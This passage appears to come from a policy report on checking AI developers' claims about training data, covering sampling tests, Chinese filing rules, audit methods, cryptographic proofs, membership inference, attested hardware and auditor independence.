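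Other clauses include no number. For example, developers that use foreign data must combine it with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion, and the assessment method is to check whether the proportion is reasonable.

### Sampling with software

The software test samples 10% of the corpus, which is 1.5 billion pages out of 15 billion, so chance hardly affects the result. The result depends on the quality of the software, which uses either a keyword search or a classifier (a model trained to sort content into categories). If 5% of a corpus is unacceptable and the classifier recognises 30% of that, it flags 1.5% of the items and the corpus passes. A better classifier that recognises 90% flags 4.5%, and the same corpus fails. The developer chooses the classifier and so has a reason to prefer the worse one.

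It can also use the same classifier to filter the data and then to test what remains. The filter has already removed everything the classifier recognises, so the corpus will score 100% whatever else it contains. Requiring a different classifier for the test would help, as would reporting how many unacceptable items people found by hand that the classifier had missed.

The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries and be updated every week. The standard sets minimum numbers of keywords only for the "core values" and discrimination risks, so a corpus full of trade secrets could pass a keyword search. Because the list changes, a corpus can also pass one week and fail the next, so an assessor repeating the test needs to know which version the developer used.

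### Who runs the tests

Under TC260-003, developers can run the assessment themselves or hire an outside agency. They mark every provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence or reasons. A developer that fails the sampling test can still submit its report, but the report must conclude that the developer only partially meets the requirements. If the developer did the assessment itself, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the whole assessment and for its legal part must sign the report.

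The report is part of a filing with the regulator. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, explains in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the filing requirement covers most public chatbots.

An official guide for companies in Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the steps for filing a large model. The company assesses itself and sends the provincial internet regulator its report, its rules for labelling data, its blocked keywords and its test questions. It also provides test accounts, some with its extra moderation rules switched on and some without. The provincial regulator reviews the documents and tests the model, then the national regulator does its own review. A company that fails at the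 provincial stage can revise its documents or model and resubmit.

The regulators can therefore see for themselves how the model behaves, but the guide does not list access to the training data among the things a company provides. They seem to rely mainly on what the company reports about the data.

### Evidence on compliance

国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the national internet regulator, reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications, which use an already filed model, had completed a simpler registration. The regulator publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate for the sampling tests or learn how many developers first scored below 96%.

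The other evidence is anecdotal and mostly from 2024, before the final standard. Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that, according to industry insiders, essentially no developer had hired an outside agency. Chinese lawyers thought the rules on tracing data and protecting intellectual property were hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing said companies could hide data that broke the rules. In its 2026 introduction to the translation of the national standard, CSET also doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, given how competitive and fast-moving Chinese AI development is. NetEase, which sells compliance services, said however that provincial regulators often demanded higher scores than the standard required. Its examples concerned test questions for the model, not samples of training data, and it benefits if developers believe the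 tests are hard.

According to Bit Wise, Alibaba argued in April 2024 for fewer controls on training data and more on what models produce. The argument is reasonable for offensive content, since a model may never repeat an insult from its training data. It is less convincing for licences and personal data, because collecting a text can infringe someone's rights even if the model never reproduces it.

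### Using the same form for other subjects

A documentation standard could use random samples for several questions that European and American documents now answer with a tick or a paragraph:

| Subject | Question about each sampled item | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Does it contain a private person's phone number or home address? | Deciding who is a private person |
| Licences | Does the developer have a record of permission to use it? | Permission for an article may not cover its photographs |
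| Duplicates | Does the corpus contain another copy? | Someone has to search the whole corpus and define a near-copy |

The standard would not need to set a pass mark. Suppose a fictional company, Harbour AI, checks 4,000 random pages from its training data and finds private phone numbers or addresses on 12. It could report a rate of 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 0.5%. An assessor with access to the sample could check that count even if experts disagreed about what rate is acceptable. Reporting the rate is much more informative than ticking a box to say that the data include personal information.

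Judging items one at a time does not work for every question. For example, 4,000 news articles could each be acceptable even if together they describe nearly every surgeon as a man. Sampling also cannot determine how much Estonian a model needs, although it can measure how much of the corpus is in Estonian. A clean sample does not show how the model will behave, which GB/T 45654 tests separately by requiring at least 90% of the model's answers to 1,000 questions to be acceptable.

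## Checking that the documentation is true

Developers write their own documentation, and most schemes do not require anyone outside the company to compare it with evidence. Such a comparison can go to four depths:

| Check | Question | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Has the developer filled in the field? | The document |
| Consistency | Do the entries agree with one another? | The whole document and the company's other public statements |
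| Records | Do the entries match the developer's records? | Access to files, systems and staff |
| Model | Do the entries match the model itself? | The model, and often the probabilities it assigns to words |

Suppose Harbour AI, a fictional company, runs a chatbot and writes in a new model's documentation, "We used no user conversations in training." A program can check completeness by finding the answer "No" in the field on user data, but this doesn't show whether the answer is true.

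To check consistency, an assessor reads the rest of the document, which lists 40 million tokens of "support dialogues" among the data for later training. Harbour AI's privacy policy also allows the company to train on chats unless users object. Neither fact proves the claim false, since the dialogues could be old emails, but the assessor now knows to ask where the dialogues came from.

The records show that an engineer exported the support dialogues from the chatbot's database in May and removed the names. Harbour AI replies that anonymous text is no longer a user conversation. The dispute is now about wording, and a standard could have prevented it by defining "user conversation" to include edited, anonymised and rewritten versions.

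Finally, the assessor can test whether the model assigns unusually high probability to real conversations from the database. A clear positive result would be strong evidence against the claim even if the records looked clean, but a negative result would be much weaker evidence for it.

### From a statement back to the records

An auditor checking records usually starts with a sample of statements. If Harbour AI lists 300 datasets, the auditor might take the ten largest and 50 others at random. For each, the auditor asks for the manifest (a list of the files with their sources, dates and sizes), the log of the filtering run and the contract or licence, and compares them with the published entry.

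This catches datasets that the company invented or misdescribed, but not datasets that it left out, because the auditor samples only from the company's list. So the auditor also has to start with the files that the training computers read and check them against the documentation. Financial auditors also check in both directions, because a company can both invent sales and hide debts. Starting from the computers matters most when the company claims that something was absent. For example, the auditor could list every export from the chatbot's database during the project and find out where each one went.

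A company could alter its records before the auditor arrives. Hashes, short codes that change whenever a file changes, can expose this if an outsider already holds them. With a Merkle tree, the company only has to hand over one 32-byte code, which it produces by hashing the files, hashing the results in pairs, and repeating until a single hash remains. An outside service adds the date and a digital signature to this code. For a corpus of 15 billion web pages, the company can later prove that a particular page was included by supplying 34 more hashes, about one kilobyte in total. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a manifest that ties the data sources, the preprocessing code and the rules on eligible data to one such code.

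A dated hash shows that the records have not changed since that date, but they may have been false from the start. If Harbour AI left the conversations out of its manifest in January, the hash will still match the false manifest.

### Replaying part of the training

Even an accurate manifest does not show that the listed data produced this particular model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the term "proof of training data" for a procedure that could show this. In the paper's version, the developer gives a verifier the data, the code and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), which the verifier can check in several ways.

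One way to check the documentation is to repeat a stretch of training. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the declared data and sees whether the result comes close to the next checkpoint. It will not match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the verifier can repeat only a few stretches.

Another test takes less compute and only has to check 1% of the data. Models briefly overfit to text they have just seen, so if the developer trained on a batch of text just before checkpoint 9, that checkpoint should predict the batch better than checkpoint 8 does.

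The verifier also has to rule out a false dataset that the developer constructed afterwards to fit the finished model. Choi and colleagues therefore calculate the random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the data, from the data themselves:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents, and r is a random number the developer chooses. Changing one character in one document produces a completely different order, which will not match the checkpoints.

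The new tests used about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any retraining. In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, they could detect when a developer had skipped even a small share of the declared data.

Undeclared data are harder to catch. The verifier cannot test the model's memory of a text that nobody has disclosed, so only retraining will reveal such text. Large additions cause a visible jump between checkpoints, so the verifier knows where to look, but a modest amount of extra data in a few places does not cause one. The GPT-2 run had 18 stretches, so if a developer hid conversations in one of them and the verifier retrained two at random, the chance of finding them would be 11%.

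The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, because nobody knows the data in advance. That is a serious gap for Harbour AI's claim, since users' chats and ratings are most useful in the later stages of training, when developers often use reinforcement learning.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes training software that records evidence of the training run as it happens. At every update, the software adds fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after the update to a signed, tamper-evident log. It also replays randomly chosen updates. A verifier can later check whether a given text was in the training data without seeing the rest of the data. On a model with two billion parameters, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. With 19% overhead, a run of 4.3 million chip-hours would need about 0.8 million more, but nobody has shown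 that the overhead stays the same for much larger models.

The more updates a developer falsified, the more likely the replays are to catch it. If the software replays 1% of updates, the chance of replaying at least one of k falsified updates is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 10% for 10 updates, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300.

The program that signs the log is the weak point because it runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer cannot copy or alter it. Cryptographers have broken many programs protected this way. A cryptographic proof could replace the disguise but would be slower.

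### Testing the finished model

An outsider without the developer's records can still try membership inference, which looks for signs that a model was trained on a particular text. The usual sign is that the model assigns the text a higher probability than it would have without that training. But a model also assigns high probabilities to simple or common text it was not trained on, and many published tests failed to distinguish this from the effect of training.

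Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this problem with an experiment. They repeated a 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents, chose one from each pair by coin toss and inserted it into the training data. They then compared this run with the institute's own, which used the same data without the insertions.

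After one exposure, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85% of the main pairs. Yet at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the main test detected only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once. If someone screened 100,000 documents, of which the developer had used 200, the test would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 998.

A refined statistic and a separate threshold for each type of text raised the detection rate to 31%, mostly by catching short texts. For scientific papers, the rate also rose with repetition, from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight. After the full official procedure for later training, 89% of the average effect remained.

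Collections are much easier to detect than single documents. With 13 matched pairs, a test at the usual 5% significance level had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents. That test used a comparison model that no outsider would have. With an earlier published checkpoint instead, it needed 87 pairs. The two groups of documents must also be the same type. When Banaei and colleagues compared forum posts with 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time, because the model had seen other papers like them.

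A positive result can also come from a copy of the record. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that a score from the model alone cannot prove that the developer used that exact record. For example, if a user pasted a news article into Harbour AI's chatbot, the model may have been trained on a copy of the article from the web instead.

An auditor could avoid much of this difficulty by planning ahead. Suppose the auditor invents 200 conversations, picks 100 of them at random, and enters those through ordinary accounts months before training. If the finished model predicts those 100 better than the other 100, Harbour AI probably trained on conversations. Because the selection was random, the other 100 serve as the matched texts that outsiders normally lack. But if the company trained on only 1% of its conversations, chosen at random, there is a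 37% chance that it used none of the planted ones.

### Why absence is harder to prove

One document can prove that a developer used a source, but proving that the developer did not use it requires accounting for all the data they used, including data that reached the model indirectly. For example, Harbour AI might have trained an older model on conversations and then used that model to generate training text for the new one.

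A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that a document was not used. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that Harbour AI used a particular document, and the main test from the OLMo experiment finds nothing. The test would find nothing for 96.2% of documents that the company used and 99% of documents that it did not use, so the probability falls only to 49%.

Measuring the total amount of training does not help much either. If Harbour AI trained on 12 trillion tokens and added 100 million tokens of conversations, the conversations would make up 0.0008% of the total, far below any realistic tolerance in the records.

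*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) called for research on how to verify that a developer had not used a dataset. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a test called PRISM in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*. It is based on the observation that language models which have not seen a set of documents tend to agree on which ones are hard to predict. In one comparison on Wikipedia text, a small model's ranking of documents by difficulty had a correlation of 0.84 with the ranking from a model that had not seen the text. The correlation fell to 0.25 after the small model was trained on the text.

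To use PRISM, the verifier needs a reference model that was certainly not trained on the documents. The verifier copies this model and trains the copy both on the documents and to imitate the model under investigation. If the investigated model's ranking is closer to the reference model's than to the copy's, this is evidence that the developer did not use the documents. The test correctly ruled out training on every unused dataset that Shetty and colleagues tried, and it can work with as few as 100 documents.

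PRISM suits private conversations quite well, because other companies' models are unlikely to have seen them. But the verifier needs the conversations and the probabilities the model assigns to words, and many providers do not offer those probabilities. The test also treats a dataset as a whole, so it would probably not detect that a developer had used a small part of it.

For now, a narrower claim is better. Harbour AI could write, "Between 1 January and 30 June, no account on the training computers had permission to read the conversation database, and we exported no data from it." An auditor can check this against access settings and logs. The claim doesn't rule out every indirect route, but two auditors would probably reach the same verdict.

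### Cryptographic proofs and attested chips

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince an auditor that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a particular model produced an output, proofs that every training step used the declared data, and proofs of a single property of the training. Proofs covering every training step are the most relevant to training data, but they require by far the most computation.

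*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image model. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take more than six months, and probably longer because GPT-2 is a larger model.

Liang and colleagues' method lets a developer prove how the finished model performs. The developer first commits to the model by handing over a code calculated from its parameters. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this, so the developer cannot adapt the model to them. The developer then runs the test and proves that the committed model achieved the reported score. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second.

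This could be very useful for checking the test results in a model's documentation, since an auditor could confirm a score without receiving the model. It does not show which data the developer trained on.

Attested hardware is another way to check what a company ran. Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the computer, calculate a hash of the program and sign it with a key built into the chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how this protection now extends to graphics processors, which do most AI training. The main processor and the graphics processors each supply signed evidence of their state, and the graphics processors release their encryption keys only after that evidence is verified.

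Older hardware protects only the main processor. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that training a large model entirely on the protected processor is often impractical. It proposes leaving the heavy calculations to fast, unprotected chips while the protected program repeats a random sample of them.

Attestation can show that a particular filtering program processed files with particular hashes, but not where the files came from. If the program rejects everything labelled "user conversation", an employee can get a conversation past it by changing the label. The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the chip. In 2025 researchers extracted signing keys from some Intel and AMD processors with inexpensive equipment connected to the memory. An AI company that owns its computers has the physical access this attack requires.

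### Who checks the checkers

All these methods depend on a competent checker who is free to report a bad result. Accreditation is the usual way to establish that a checker meets both conditions. An accreditation body, usually a national one, assesses whether a certifier meets a standard for certifiers, and the body can withdraw its approval.

ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. A certifier may not design the product it certifies or advise the client on it, and the people who decide on a certificate must not have carried out the evaluation. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, and adds further requirements, including on auditors' knowledge of AI.

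A management-system certificate shows that a company has procedures for governing its AI work, but it is not evidence that a particular statement about training data is true. A certifier working under ISO/IEC 17065 could check such statements, but it would need a documentation standard with fixed requirements to certify them against.

An auditor's independence is of little use without access to the evidence. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, signed it off without reading the underlying reports. An AI auditor needs read access to storage and logs, the right to choose the sample, and interviews with engineers without their managers present. The auditor's report should list any requests the company refused.

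Whistleblowers can reveal what a sample of records will not, such as a second dataset that the company left out of its records. The AI Office has a confidential reporting tool, and EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An engineer who exported conversations for Harbour AI could disprove the company's claim. But auditors can't count on someone coming forward, and a report may be false, so they still have to check the logs.

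### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers because it has too few staff and the manufacturers' engineers know the aircraft best. The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known failure of this arrangement.

Boeing gave the MAX a flight-control function called MCAS, which could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. MCAS was originally designed to move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing, Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees but did not send the FAA any certification documents describing the change. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. Two MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

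The documents the FAA had about MCAS no longer matched the aircraft. Anyone who compared the figure in the safety assessment with the one in the flight software would have found the discrepancy without having to judge whether 2.5 degrees was safe. Someone still had to make that judgement, but the engineers responsible for it had the wrong figure.

The employees who acted for the FAA also depended on Boeing for their careers. In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure. In 2020 Congress kept the delegation system but required the FAA to approve each employee and introduced penalties for supervisors who interfere with their work.

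An AI regulator that wants to verify logs and datasets will have the same shortage of staff, and will probably have to rely on developers' employees or on auditors whom developers pay. The MAX case suggests that the regulator should at least approve these people, hear from them directly and check some of their work itself. The regulator should also require developers to report changes made to a model after an assessment, because those changes can make an accurate document false.

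### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

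| What each company should have | Due |
|---|---|
| Its own safety-monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards that the controls have to meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

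The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, complains that the Accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair, because nothing in the published deadlines would stop a company from having its controls assessed by the firm that designed them.

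There is also a problem with the order of the deadlines. An audit compares evidence with requirements that existed beforehand, and the companies have to hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. An auditor who starts on 1 January could use several other documents, none of which quite fits:

| Possible basis | What the auditor could establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
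| The company's published safety framework | Whether the company ran the tests it promised | The company wrote the promises |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company has and follows management procedures | Says little about any one model |
| The EU's Model Documentation Form | Whether dates, quantities and compute match the logs | Sets no tolerance for errors |
| NIST's draft templates | Whether the required fields contain information | Still a draft, and accuracy is only a recommendation |

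Desai also points to a new combination of SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security and related controls, and AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents with quarterly tests. The combination may suit companies that sell agents, but it is not designed to verify what a developer writes about its training data.

When there is no suitable standard, accountants have a simpler option called agreed-upon procedures. The client and the accountant decide in advance exactly what the accountant will do, and the accountant reports the findings without giving an overall opinion. An AI auditor could report, "We selected 60 datasets at random and asked for the contract or licence for each. The company supplied 57." Readers would have to decide whether 57 is good enough, and the company could choose easy procedures. But the six companies could start this in January, and their results would be comparable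 if they all agreed to the same procedures.

### Checking without publishing

The trade-secret objection, which xAI raises in its lawsuit against California, applies much less to inspection by an auditor bound to secrecy by law or contract than to publication. Amironesei and Dunietz expect public documentation to be less comprehensive than what developers give to regulators or keep for themselves. A developer could therefore keep one detailed internal record and derive the public version from it, and an auditor could check that the two agree.

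For Harbour AI's claim about conversations, the information might divide like this:

| Who sees it | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | The claim, the dated hash of the manifest, the auditor's name, the checks performed and any exceptions |
| The auditor | The manifest, access logs, contracts and records of database exports |
| Only the auditor's software, on the company's computers | The conversations and the model's parameters |

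The last row matters because an auditor who took the conversations away would create a new privacy risk. Choi and colleagues suggest running such checks on an isolated computer system that both sides trust, and otherwise giving the verifier only hashes. Encryption alone is not enough because, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out, verifiers would have to decrypt the model's parameters to run their tests.

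Hashes can still reveal the information they are meant to hide. If Harbour AI published the hash of every domain it had crawled, a competitor could hash a list of known domains and look for matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each domain name before hashing it, and giving the numbers only to the auditor.

Cryptographic proofs could eventually reduce what the auditor has to see. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first commits to its dataset and model and proves that the model was trained on that dataset. An auditor can later request calculations on them, such as the number of items from a particular publisher, and receive an answer with a proof that it is correct, without seeing the data. Proving the training is still too expensive for large language models.

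When checking is confidential, the public has to rely on the auditor, so the published part of the report has to be specific. A user learns almost nothing from "An independent auditor reviewed our data practices." Harbour AI's users would learn much more from a statement that the auditor examined all 212 exports from the conversation database, traced 209 of them to uses other than training, and could not trace the other three.
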